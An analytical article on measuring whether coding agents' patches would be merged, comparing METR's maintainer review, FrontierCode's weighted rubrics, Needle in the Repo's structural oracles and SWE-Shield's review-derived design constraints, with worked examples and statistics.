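Maintainers who asked for changes gave their main reason. "Code quality" meant that a patch was verbose or did not meet the project's standards. "Breaks other code" meant that it damaged unrelated code. "Core functionality" meant that it did not resolve the issue or had bugs. METR put rejections with no recorded reason in a separate category.

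The first category consists mainly of breaches of unwritten requirements, while the other two are functional defects. According to Ritter, maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code. Failures of core functionality were more common, and The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to them.

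Researchers who strengthen the benchmark's tests have found many such errors. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier estimates of wrong patches that passed: 7.8% of passing patches from three systems, and 12.75% of the patches in a sample from an agent using GPT-4. *SWE-Proof* (2026) used a more aggressive check, in which an automated auditor tried to write, for each passing patch, a new test that the golden patch would pass and the agent's patch would fail. The auditor succeeded for 26.8% of the patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified.

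Such differences are not always mistakes. In METR's array example, the agent's function returns the array, while the human's returns nothing. The issue did not specify either, but an auditor could easily write a test that only the human version passes. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which also adds stronger tests, found that the tests it added were tied to the golden patch's particular behaviour in 53 of 500 tasks. Still, most of the problems such tests catch seem to be real. In a manual check of 100 patches that passed the original tests but failed the new ones, 47 had logic errors and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

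Maintainers rejected about 60% of METR's test-passing patches before any adjustment. If 8% to 27% of the test-passing patches had functional errors, and maintainers noticed them all, those errors would explain between an eighth and just under half of the rejections. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different agents and tasks, but it suggests that METR's headline figure is too high as a measure of rejections over unwritten requirements alone.

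METR's results do not show which code quality requirements agents breach most often, because the code quality category groups complaints about scope, naming, duplication and other problems together. The category also misses some breaches, because a maintainer who found a bug in a sprawling patch would record the bug as the main reason for rejecting it.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches differ considerably between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found broken core functionality in more of its passing patches. The share of patches that maintainers accepted barely rose with Claude Opus 4, but many failures were now due only to poor code quality instead of failed tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially worse than the Anthropic models.

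GPT-5 is a good example of what a test score can hide, because it passed the tests about as often as the two newest Claude models. METR also expressed each model's results as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Test-passing patches reviewed | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
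| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The horizons are less reliable than the merge rates. Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are of similar length, and no model had close to half its patches accepted overall, so METR had to extrapolate to very short tasks. The difference between 2 and 8 minutes may mean little. METR is confident only that tests greatly overstate the horizon.

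### Agents had one attempt

Each agent submitted one patch and never saw the maintainer's comments. Human contributors rarely work this way. The golden patches had been through review before their projects merged them, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that merged code often results from long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. METR was comparing the agents' first drafts with finished human work. Nobody measured how often the same maintainers would accept a human's first draft, but the rate could be well below 68%.

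A bad first review is also a weak predictor of whether a patch will eventually succeed. Hirao and colleagues found that projects later merged 71% of patches that had received positive and negative scores of equal strength. Many of the agents' faults, such as a missing page of documentation, look easy to correct. METR accepts this objection and does not argue that agents cannot pass review. It thinks better prompting could remove many of the remaining problems.

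However, the objection does not justify the benchmark score, because SWE-bench also gives an agent one attempt, and METR compared the tests' and maintainers' verdicts on the same patches. A score of 60% overstates the share of issues an agent can resolve without help.

Revision also takes work from reviewers, which a merge rate after several rounds would not show. Someone has to read the first draft and explain what is wrong with it, which means telling the agent about a requirement that was previously unwritten. An agent that duplicates a helper and removes the copy when a maintainer points it out has followed an instruction, but it may duplicate another helper in its next patch. METR suggests that a fairer experiment would compare how long agents and humans take to reach a finished patch, including all the rounds of review.

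### Whether the gap is growing

METR also estimated that, from one model to the next, adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level and could be due to chance.

The trend also depends heavily on which models and projects are included. Without GPT-5, which was not the best model when it came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the merge rate rose faster than the test score. METR treats the trend as only weak evidence.

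Even if the difference is real, it doesn't mean that newer models' passing patches are worse. METR's adjusted and unadjusted trends together imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted merge rates by about 18. If maintainers had always accepted the same share of passing patches, 58% after adjustment, the merge rate would have risen by about 16 points a year, and the gap would have widened by 12 points a year because more patches passed. The measured gap widened slightly less, by 9.6 points a year.

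The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a much stronger conclusion from the same five models, namely that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. It compared three descriptions of the merge rates: a steady rise, a single step up followed by a plateau, and no change. For each description, the author left out one model at a time, fitted the description to the other four and predicted the missing merge rate. No change had the lowest average squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the steady rise.

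Five data points are too few to support this conclusion. The rising line typically misses by about 11 percentage points and the flat line by about 10, which is hardly any difference. The method also puts a sloping line at a disadvantage when there is so little data, because leaving out the first or last model means extrapolating from the other four. And if the scores were decisive, they would also rule out the step that the author believes took place, since the flat line did better than the step too.

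Readers who replied to a copy of *Are LLMs not getting better?* on the forum LessWrong also pointed out that the line partly reflects which models METR picked, since the five models differ in company and size. Three are mid-sized Claude models, one is a large Claude model, and one is from OpenAI. A merge rate can also stay flat while patches improve, because a maintainer accepts a patch only when nothing serious is wrong with it. An agent that used to make three mistakes per patch and now makes one may still have every patch sent back. METR's finding that Opus 4's failures had become less serious fits this pattern.

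According to The Decoder, study co-author Joel Becker argues that even a tenfold shortfall would not last long if capabilities double every three to six months. Going from 8 minutes to 50 takes fewer than three doublings. At that pace, some model released between mid-2026 and early 2027 would do as well with maintainers as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on tests. This assumes that mergeability improves as fast as test performance, which METR's data are too noisy to confirm.

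Models have advanced since then. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. That trend doesn't show how many of the newer models' patches a maintainer would merge. Newer benchmarks such as FrontierCode (The Context, *FrontierCode*, 2026) grade recent models against criteria that maintainers helped to write, but nobody appears to have repeated METR's blind review with any model released after Claude Sonnet 4.5.

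## Benchmarks that grade more than test results

METR's maintainers read every patch themselves, so testing a new model the same way means hiring them again. It would be cheaper to have maintainers write down what they look for once and let programs check later patches against that list. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, took this approach in FrontierCode, a benchmark it released in June 2026 and has since revised. *Needle in the Repo*, a smaller academic benchmark, checks one main design rule per task without using maintainers or AI graders.

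### How FrontierCode scores a patch

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. Each SWE-bench task comes from one past pull request, while these maintainers also used chains of several pull requests and informal requests. The agent receives a description of the task and the project's general instructions on testing, linting and style. The descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, so the agent has to work out more from the code.

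For each task, the maintainer writes a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The criteria cover six questions:

- Does the patch solve the problem?
- Does it break anything that worked before?
- Does it pass the project's build, lint and style checks?
- Do the agent's own tests capture the behaviour that the task asks for?
- Does the patch change only what it needs to?
- Does the code follow the project's conventions and a sound design, and can other people read it easily?

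SWE-bench grades only the first two. In FrontierCode, the maintainer also marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is something that would make the maintainer refuse the patch on its own, such as a bug, a serious slowdown or a change to files the task has nothing to do with. Non-blockers are usually matters of style and readability. If criterion *i* has weight *wᵢ*, and *xᵢ* is 1 when the patch meets it and 0 when it does not, then:

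- score = 0, if the patch fails any blocker
- score = Σ*wᵢxᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*, if it meets them all

An invented rubric for the `parse_date` bug shows the effect. Patch A is the one-line fix, and Patch B is the rewrite that renames the `fmt` argument and adds a second helper that removes spaces.

| Criterion | Weight | Blocker | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses a date with a trailing space | 3 | Yes | Met | Met |
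| Passes the existing tests | 2 | Yes | Met | Met |
| Keeps the argument name `fmt` | 2 | Yes | Met | Failed |
| Calls the existing helper `trim` | 2 | No | Met | Failed |
| Adds a test that fails on the old code | 1 | No | Failed | Failed |

Patch A scores 9 out of 10, or 90%. Patch B meets criteria worth 5 points but scores zero because it fails a blocker. Restoring only the name `fmt` would raise its score to 70%. The patch would still return `None` for unreadable dates, which the accounting program cannot handle, but the rubric has no criterion for that fault because its author didn't think of it.

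Cognition runs each model five times on every task and averages the results. Five attempts that scored 90%, 90%, 70%, 0% and 0% would average 50%. Cognition also reports a pass rate, the share of attempts that meet every blocker, which would be 60% here. Dividing the overall average by the pass rate gives the average score of the passing patches, which is 83% in this example.

Cognition (2026) reported a score of 53.8% and a pass rate of 57.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 on the full set of tasks. Dividing the score by the pass rate gives an average of about 93% for its passing patches. Even if blockers carried half the weight, those patches would have met about 87% of the non-blocking criteria, so nearly all the lost points came from failed blockers. Some blockers concern ordinary correctness, and neither the score nor the pass rate shows whether a patch got zero for a bug or for breaking an unwritten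 requirement. A low FrontierCode score is evidence that a maintainer would refuse many of a model's patches, but it gives little indication of why.

### How it checks each criterion

FrontierCode uses hidden tests to check whether a patch works, much as SWE-bench does, and shell commands to run the project's build and linters. Its other methods deal with problems that SWE-bench ignores or handles badly.

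FrontierCode grades the agent's own tests by running them on the unfixed code, where they must fail. Django and scikit-learn also require this, but it is only half of their requirement. A new test can fail on the old code for a trivial reason, such as a typo or a call to a function that did not exist yet, so it must also pass on the new code and check something worthwhile.

Scope criteria set limits on the diff. The maintainer can list which files the agent may change, may not change or must delete, and can cap the number of files, the changed lines or the net growth of the code. For `parse_date`, a maintainer might allow 20 changed lines in the date file and its test file. Patch B would pass, because line limits catch sprawling patches but not the needless rewriting of a short function. For finer limits, a language model can check whether the changes stay inside a particular function, which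 would catch the extra helper that Patch B adds outside `parse_date`.

A third method reduces false rejects over function names and the wording of error messages. Cognition built a tool called mutagent, which uses a language model to edit the tests, or sometimes the application code, to match the agent's choices. The tests then run as usual. If the hidden tests call a new function `parse_dates` and the agent named it `parse_date_list`, mutagent can change the name in the tests.

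Such a tool could also hide a real fault. Patch B uses the name `date_format` instead of `fmt`, which breaks the accounting program, and the tests would not catch this if the tool updated them to match. Someone has to decide for each task which names the agent was free to choose.

Finally, a model judge, which is a language model that grades the patch against written criteria, assesses qualities such as idiom and readability. It scores the diff, and the score must reach a set threshold. A member of the FrontierCode team who posts as swyx said the benchmark has about 3,000 criteria, or 20 per task, and guessed that a model judge grades about 60% of them. Much of the benchmark therefore depends on how closely the judge agrees with the maintainer who wrote the criterion, and Lu and colleagues give no figure for that agreement.

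### Two patches with the same output

One of the few tasks that Cognition has made public comes from jsonschema, a command-line program written in C++. The program printed warnings from many places in the code, and the task was to send them all through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. The function had to add the prefix "warning:" and write to standard error, even when the user had not asked for detailed output.

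Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function, as in this shortened example with invented text:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n"
              << "Older tools may need them.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and wrote the rest directly to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

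```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Older tools may need them.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so a test of the output cannot distinguish them. They would behave differently only after a later change, such as making `LOG_WARNING()` write to a log file. The first version would then put the whole warning in the file, while the second would put one line there and leave the other on the screen. The maintainer made this criterion a blocker, so Opus 4.8's version scores zero regardless of the rest of the rubric.

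The maintainer's rule is reasonable, since the task was meant to put control of all warnings in one place. But the penalty is harsher than in a normal review, where the maintainer would probably leave a comment and the author would fix the lines in a few minutes. FrontierCode gives agents one attempt, as SWE-bench and METR's review did, so a patch that needs a quick fix scores the same as one that does not work at all.

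The task also shows how hard it is to say whether a requirement is unwritten. The description required the new function in every warning message in the codebase. A strict reader could say that this already covers the second line of a warning. Opus 4.8's patch fits a looser reading, in which each warning only has to begin with the new function.

### Scores from June to October 2026

FrontierCode 1.0 had three nested sets of tasks: Extended (all 150), Main (the hardest 100) and Diamond (the hardest 50). When Cognition released it in June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model, scored 37% on Extended but only 3.8% on Diamond.

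Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released shortly afterwards, scored 29.3%, compared with 13.4% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on version 1.1.

That figure is not directly comparable with Opus 4.8's 34.3% in June because Cognition had changed the rules. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that version 1.1 allows agents to use the internet but gives zero to any run that consulted a source containing the solution. This penalty by itself can only lower scores, so it cannot account for the rise, but Cognition may have made other changes.

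Version 2.0, from late October 2026, is a different and harder test. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for eight models on both versions:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
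| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

All eight scores fell because the new tasks are harder. They come from 55% more projects and include security fixes and performance work. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines, in codebases that are 25% larger.

The tasks also have 43% more blockers, which matters a great deal when one failure means a zero. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each blocker, independently of the others. It will meet all the blockers about 48% of the time if a task has seven, but only 35% of the time if it has ten, which is 43% more. Real blockers are not independent or equally hard, but the example shows how a longer list alone can lower a score by about a quarter.

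The harder version separates the models better. Fewer than 11 points separated the first model from the eighth on version 1.1, compared with almost 28 on version 2.0. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each lost about 10 points, while the other six lost between 19 and 27. Models that score similarly on shorter tasks can evidently differ a lot when the changes are larger and there are more requirements.

### Thoroughness

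Many of the new requirements in version 2.0 concern what Cognition calls thoroughness. These criteria cover correct behaviour that the prompt does not mention but that an agent could infer from the prompt and the code. In Cognition's first example, the prompt describes a bug in one part of the program, and the same bug exists in a similar part. A thorough agent fixes both.

Patch A would fail such a criterion because it leaves the same bug in `parse_time`. A scope criterion could instead allow changes only inside `parse_date`. The agent has to guess from the project's usual practice which criterion the maintainer chose when writing the rubric.

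Cognition contrasts this with benchmarks whose prompts state nearly every requirement. It cites a task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, in which the agent must write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. The prompt lists which features the agent can leave out, specifies how to compare values of different types, and gives the 5,000-fold speed-up that the hidden check requires. An agent can do well on that task by following instructions and solving a hard technical problem, whereas thoroughness criteria test whether it notices problems that nobody has pointed out.

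Tests can check most such criteria once somebody has thought of them. For example, a hidden test that parses a time with a trailing space would catch Patch A's omission. Version 2.0 is therefore harder partly because agents must write correct code from a vague request, and its lower scores are not evidence that newer agents write uglier code than the earlier scores suggested.

### Conflicts of interest, secrecy and noise

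Cognition sells a coding agent and trains its own models, including SWE-2, so it has a commercial interest in which models do well. The results so far do not suggest that it tuned the new version to favour SWE-2, which fell from third of the eight models on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0.

Outsiders can check little of this, because Cognition keeps nearly all the tasks private so that models cannot train on them. It lets model developers run the benchmark, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* includes its own implementation of version 2.0, with 132 tasks and three attempts at each. An independent run can confirm that a model gets roughly the score Cognition reports, but readers cannot tell from it whether the blockers are reasonable.

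Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. FrontierCode's rule on internet use is a kind of leakage check. Publishing the hidden requirements would be harder, since an agent that had seen them would no longer have to infer them. But Cognition could release the rubrics of retired tasks, as it did with the `LOG_WARNING()` example.

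Small differences between scores may also be due to chance. For a model that scores about 50% on 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error for predicting its score on other tasks of the same kind is up to 10 points either way. Comparisons between two models are more precise because both attempt the same tasks. Even so, the 1.3-point difference between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on version 1.1 means very little.

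Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before and during a task. *What FrontierCode actually tells*, a newsletter post, compares three models at different settings on the 50 Diamond tasks. Fable 5 rose from about 11.5% at the lowest setting to roughly 31% at the highest, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 5% to 6% throughout. Opus 4.8 did slightly worse at the highest setting than at the one below. A dip that small on 50 tasks could easily be chance, though the post suggests that the model sometimes reasons its way out of a correct answer. A model that works for longer might also change more code and exceed a scope limit.

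Cognition reports each model at its best-scoring setting. Picking the highest of several noisy averages inflates scores slightly, especially for models with more settings. This method also doesn't account for differences in cost. In June, GPT-5.5 used as few as a quarter as many tokens (the units of text that models process and developers pay for) as Opus 4.8.

Cognition's best-known claim for FrontierCode's accuracy is an 81% improvement, but Lu and colleagues describe it in two ways. They say in one place that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, meaning that it accepts wrong solutions less often. In another, they say it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks, which would also include rejecting correct solutions. The first could be true without the second. If a benchmark wrongly accepts 20 patches and wrongly rejects 20, cutting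 only the wrong acceptances by 81% leaves about 4 of them, and total errors fall from 40 to 24, or by 40%. The methods above give some reason to expect fewer errors of both kinds, but the 81% figure is too ambiguous to show how many fewer.

### How far quality control removes subjectivity

Lu and colleagues accept that deciding which problems are blockers is subjective. For example, they treat mixing `LOG_WARNING()` and `std::cerr` as a blocker, but not an unclear variable name. They describe several steps meant to keep these decisions from being arbitrary.

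The maintainer first writes down the reason for each criterion. Next, the maintainer tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete patch, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. If this works, the rubric has a gap. Devin looks for further ways to cheat. The maintainer then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference one, and if it fails, the rubric is too rigid. To check that the scores distinguish good patches from mediocre ones, the maintainer writes four solutions meant to score at different points between 0% and 100%. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review the result. For a random sample of tasks, researchers also solve the task themselves.

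These steps would have improved the invented rubric for `parse_date`. A maintainer looking for a bad patch that still passes might well have tried one that returns `None` on errors, seen it score 70%, and added a blocker. The alternative solution similarly protects agents from a rubric that is too strict. If a maintainer had made failure to use `trim` a blocker, a patch that used another suitable function in the library would have shown that the requirement was too narrow.

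The Context says that this process makes the judgement more consistent and easier to trace, but not objective. That seems right, because the same maintainer writes the rubric, the bad patches and the four graded solutions. The exercise therefore shows only that the rubric matches its author's opinion. Another maintainer of the same project might disagree, since reviewers in OpenStack and Qt often gave opposing scores to the same patch.

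A direct test would be to give high-scoring and zero-scoring patches to other maintainers of the same projects, without revealing the scores, and see which they would merge. Lu and colleagues report no such test. They also give no score for human contributors, a baseline that METR needed to interpret its own results.

FrontierCode's standard may be stricter than the projects' own. In 80% of version 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request the project merged, up from 60% in version 1.0. Cognition says its reviews often found subtle edge cases in the merged code, and in one project an automated audit found a security vulnerability. These changes improve the reference solutions, but they also mean some of the original human patches might fail the rubric. A score of 45.5% therefore does not mean that maintainers would reject the other 54.5% of the work.

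### Needle in the Repo: checks written as code

*Needle in the Repo* grades patches with programs instead of model judges. Its researchers wrote 21 small C++ projects, each with a request for a change and an obvious shortcut that would make the code harder to maintain. The agent sees the code and the request, but not the rule against the shortcut. To pass, a patch must satisfy both hidden tests of its behaviour and a structural oracle, a program that examines the code for signs of the shortcut.

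Each case has one main rule, from one of nine areas:

- keeping a change local
- reusing existing code
- separating responsibilities
- adding features by extension instead of special cases
- keeping interfaces narrow and interchangeable
- limiting dependencies between modules
- keeping code testable and predictable
- giving changeable data a clear owner
- keeping side effects, such as logging, out of the core logic

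In one case, a program already has code that reads and validates search filters. The request is to accept a filter typed on one line, such as `status=open, priority=3`. A maintainable patch splits the line into its parts and hands them to the existing code. The shortcut is to write a second parser that decides for itself whether "3" is a valid number. C++ programmers would normally do that with functions called `std::stoi` or `std::isdigit`, so the oracle searches for those names. In simplified form:

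```python
if "std::stoi" in new_code or "std::isdigit" in new_code:
    fail("duplicate number checking")
```

Another check looks for field names and error messages repeated outside the files where they belong, a sign that the agent copied the validation rules. None of the 23 model configurations in the study solved this case.

The first check is a crude text search, so it would miss an agent's patch that converted the number with a different function, such as `std::from_chars`. The researchers tried each oracle on good solutions, typical shortcuts and near misses, and adjusted it until it separated them reliably. The check works because they designed the project around the rule. In most other programs, `std::stoi` is a good way to read a number, so the check would be useless there. But it gives the same answer every time, and anyone can read it. The project page for *Needle in the Repo*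 offers the cases and evaluation code for download, so others can challenge the rules, but developers can also train models on them.

Some of the rules are debatable. In one case, the agent has to extend a function that adds two numbers, first to `float` and `double` and later to `long long`, which are C++ number types. Seventeen of the 23 configurations wrote a separate one-line function for each type. The oracle requires a template, a single definition that the compiler adapts to any type, because with separate functions someone has to write another one for each new type. Many reviewers would prefer the template, but probably not all of them would reject four one-line functions.

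Of the 483 results, 64 passed the functional tests but failed the structural check, and this case accounts for 17 of them. Two other cases account for 31 more, so three of the 21 cases produced three quarters of these failures. The paper's case-by-case table adds up to only 32 such results. The larger number fits the paper's other totals, but the discrepancy is another reason to treat the rate of 64 in 483 as approximate.

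Configurations solved 53.5% of the cases that needed a single change, but only 20.6% of those with a series of requests, where the agent had to build on its own earlier code. They did worst at limiting dependencies, where 2 of 46 attempts succeeded, and best at giving data a clear owner, where 58.7% did. Each area has only two or three cases, so different cases could easily change the ranking. Models working as agents solved 45.0% of cases, and models called directly solved 28.2%. Even the agents could only read files, not compile or run anything, which probably explains some of the build errors and failed tests.

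The 64 results are 13.3% of all 483 and 27% of the 239 that passed the functional tests. The 27% is the better comparison with the roughly 60% of test-passing patches that METR's maintainers rejected before any adjustment.

The remaining difference is unsurprising because an oracle checks for one kind of fault, while a maintainer can object to anything. A patch that avoids the second parser passes even if its names are confusing and its documentation is missing. METR's rejections also include patches with bugs that the tests missed and some acceptable patches rejected by strict or inconsistent reviewers. If a patch had two independent 27% risks of failure instead of one, it would fail at least once about 46% of the time, close to METR's adjusted figure of 42%. The comparison is only rough because *Needle in the Repo* sets a trap in every task.

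## Requirements extracted from past code reviews

The rules in FrontierCode and *Needle in the Repo* were written for those benchmarks. Large projects also have years of review comments in which maintainers told contributors what to change, and often why. SWE-Shield, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues released in April 2026, uses language models to turn such comments into design constraints, which are project-specific rules on how a problem may be solved. It measures how often agents' patches comply.

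### Duplicate options in a Django form

The motivating example for SWE-Shield is a bug that Django took more than ten years to fix. A Django form can offer a list of records to choose from, and a developer can restrict that list, for example to users in the Editors or Authors group. To apply the restriction, the database joins the table of users to the table of group memberships, which produces one row per match. A user who belongs to both groups therefore appears twice in the list. Wesseling reported the problem and supplied a patch in *limit_choices_to on a ForeignKey can render duplicate options in formfield*.

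The version that Django committed called `distinct()`, which asks the database to drop repeated rows. In simplified form, the query became:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT users.* FROM users
JOIN memberships ON memberships.user_id = users.id
WHERE memberships.group_name IN ('Editors', 'Authors');
```

A database finds repeated rows by comparing the selected columns, but it cannot compare every type of column. A user called urandom reported in *Distinct queries will cause errors with some custom model fields* that PostgreSQL rejected these queries if the table had a `point` column. Another developer found a similar failure with long text columns on Oracle, and Django reverted the patch.

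Contributors later proposed removing the duplicates in Python, or grouping the rows by their unique identifier. The fix that Django eventually merged uses `Exists()`, which keeps a user if there is at least one matching membership:

```sql
SELECT users.* FROM users
WHERE EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM memberships
  WHERE memberships.user_id = users.id
  AND memberships.group_name IN ('Editors', 'Authors'));
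```

This query considers each user once, so it creates no duplicates and has no need to compare whole rows.

The bug is also a SWE-bench task. Yu and colleagues gave it to Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent running Gemini 3 Pro. The agent used `distinct()`, the approach Django had abandoned 15 years earlier, and passed every test.

The agent's patch technically has a functional defect, because a test on PostgreSQL with a `point` column would expose it. But Wesseling told a Django maintainer that the failure was hard to test, and the old discussion may be the only place a newcomer would learn of it.

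`Exists()` has drawbacks too. In *MySQL performance regression in forms.models.apply_limit_choices_to_to_formfield*, Achtemichuk reported that the new query took about 25 seconds on MySQL 5.7 with a table of 3.4 million users. A maintainer could not reproduce the problem on MySQL 8.0, and Achtemichuk went back to the old version of the function. An unqualified rule to use `Exists()` would have been wrong for that website.

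### How DesignHunter extracts constraints

For this reason, a constraint in SWE-Shield records a problem and one or more options for solving it. Each option has a suggested action, the rationale for it, a condition under which it applies, and examples from the code. For the Django bug, the problem would be duplicate rows from a join. One option would be `distinct()`, if the database can compare every column, and another would be `Exists()`.

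Yu and colleagues built DesignHunter, a tool that extracts these constraints. It splits each review discussion into windows of six comments, because some discussions run to hundreds of comments and language models tend to overlook details in the middle of a long text. A model reads one window at a time, with the previous window as background. It identifies the problems that reviewers raised, discards procedural requests such as "please rebase", and records each suggestion with the reason given for it.

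DesignHunter then checks whether the contributor adopted the suggestion. Review comments on GitHub usually point to particular lines, so the tool compares those lines in the first and final versions of the patch. If they did not change, the suggestion counts as not adopted. Otherwise, the tool uses a language model to check whether the old code went against the suggestion and the new code follows it.

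This check will miss some adopted suggestions. Suppose a reviewer, commenting on `parse_date`, notes that `parse_time` has the same bug, and the contributor fixes `parse_time` elsewhere in the file. The lines under the comment stay the same, so DesignHunter would classify the suggestion as ignored. It still keeps such suggestions as background for later steps.

The second stage brings together suggestions about the same problem. DesignHunter gives each pair a similarity score:

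similarity = 0.8 × closeness in meaning + 0.2 × closeness in the review history

Closeness in the review history is 1 for two suggestions from the same thread, 0.7 for the same review and 0.3 for the same pull request, with small bonuses for the same file or a similar date. Suggestions can form a group if their combined score for meaning and review history is at least 0.6. Without the bonuses, two suggestions from one thread need a closeness in meaning of 0.5, while two from unrelated pull requests need 0.75. For each group, a language model then either merges the suggestions into one constraint with several options or keeps them separate. Every option must be traceable to a real review comment.

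DesignHunter extracted 10,885 constraints. Two experienced developers checked a random sample of 374 and judged 90.4% of them valid.

### Matching constraints to issues

SWE-Shield links constraints to issues in two ways. It matches an issue directly with constraints that draw on the review of the pull request that fixed it. It also uses a language model to summarise the design decisions in the golden patch, then searches the constraints from other reviews for ones with a similar meaning. This produced 2,458 pairings. Two annotators reviewed them all and kept those whose constraint was supported by evidence, specific enough to check and relevant to the issue. That left 1,787 constraints for 495 issues in six projects, an average of 3.6 per issue. Django and SymPy make up the Verified variant, whose issues come from SWE-bench Verified. The other four projects make up the Pro variant, which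 uses much larger patches from SWE-Bench Pro.

Both methods start from the human fix, and some of the constraints come from the review of that fix. An agent, however, receives the project as it stood before the fix. In the Django case, an agent could have learned from the project's records that `distinct()` had caused trouble, but it could not have read the later discussion in which reviewers settled on `Exists()`. Breaking a constraint that comes from such a discussion may still make a patch unacceptable, but it doesn't show that the agent failed to learn from the project's past.

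### How well the model judge agrees with people

Three language models grade each patch against each constraint as satisfied, violated or neutral. Neutral means the constraint does not apply to what the patch changed. A grade of satisfied or violated needs two of the three votes, and any other result counts as neutral.

Yu and colleagues report that at least two of the three models agreed 95.25% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if three judges chose among three labels at random, at least two would agree 78% of the time.

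A comparison with human judgement is more informative. Two developers graded a sample of 318 patches and agreed with the models on 80.8%. Yu and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures are inconsistent, because 80.8% agreement on three labels cannot give a kappa much above 0.7. The kappa may instead describe how well the two developers agreed with each other. The models still differed from the developers on about one patch in five, and it is unclear whether they were usually too strict or too lenient. Later attempts to automate review with model judges face the same difficulty.

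### Passing tests and satisfying constraints

A patch counts as satisfying the design constraints if at least one applies and the patch meets every constraint that applies. If it breaks any of them, it counts as a violation.

On the Verified variant, agents passed the tests on 70% to 77% of issues but satisfied the constraints on only 33% to 43%. On the Pro variant, they passed the tests on 13% to 43% and satisfied the constraints on 39% to 50%. Some of the shortfall comes from patches to which no constraint applied. Of the remaining patches, 43% to 57% satisfied the constraints.

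One typical breach concerned a Django function that locks a file. Reviewers wanted it to catch only `BlockingIOError`, which Python raises when another program holds the lock. The agent's patch caught every `OSError`, including disk and permission failures. Like Patch B's `return None`, this hides errors the caller may need to know about.

Models that passed more tests were only slightly better at satisfying the constraints. On the Pro variant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests about three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same agent framework, but the share of issues on which it satisfied the constraints was only 9 percentage points higher.

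The same weak relationship appears between individual patches. These are the results for Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro on 243 issues, with the counts worked back from the published percentages:

| | Satisfied the constraints | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 84 | 103 | 187 |
| Failed the tests | 20 | 36 | 56 |

The agent satisfied the constraints in 45% of the patches that passed and 36% of those that failed. Cramér's V summarises the strength of such a relationship in one number. For a table with two rows and two columns, it is the difference between the products of the diagonals, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

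*V* = |84 × 36 − 103 × 20| / √(187 × 56 × 104 × 139) ≈ 0.08

*V* would be 0 if the two percentages were equal, and 1 if every passing patch satisfied the constraints and every failing patch did not. Yu and colleagues report 0.07 for this agent after a standard correction for small samples, and a maximum of 0.1157 across all agents.

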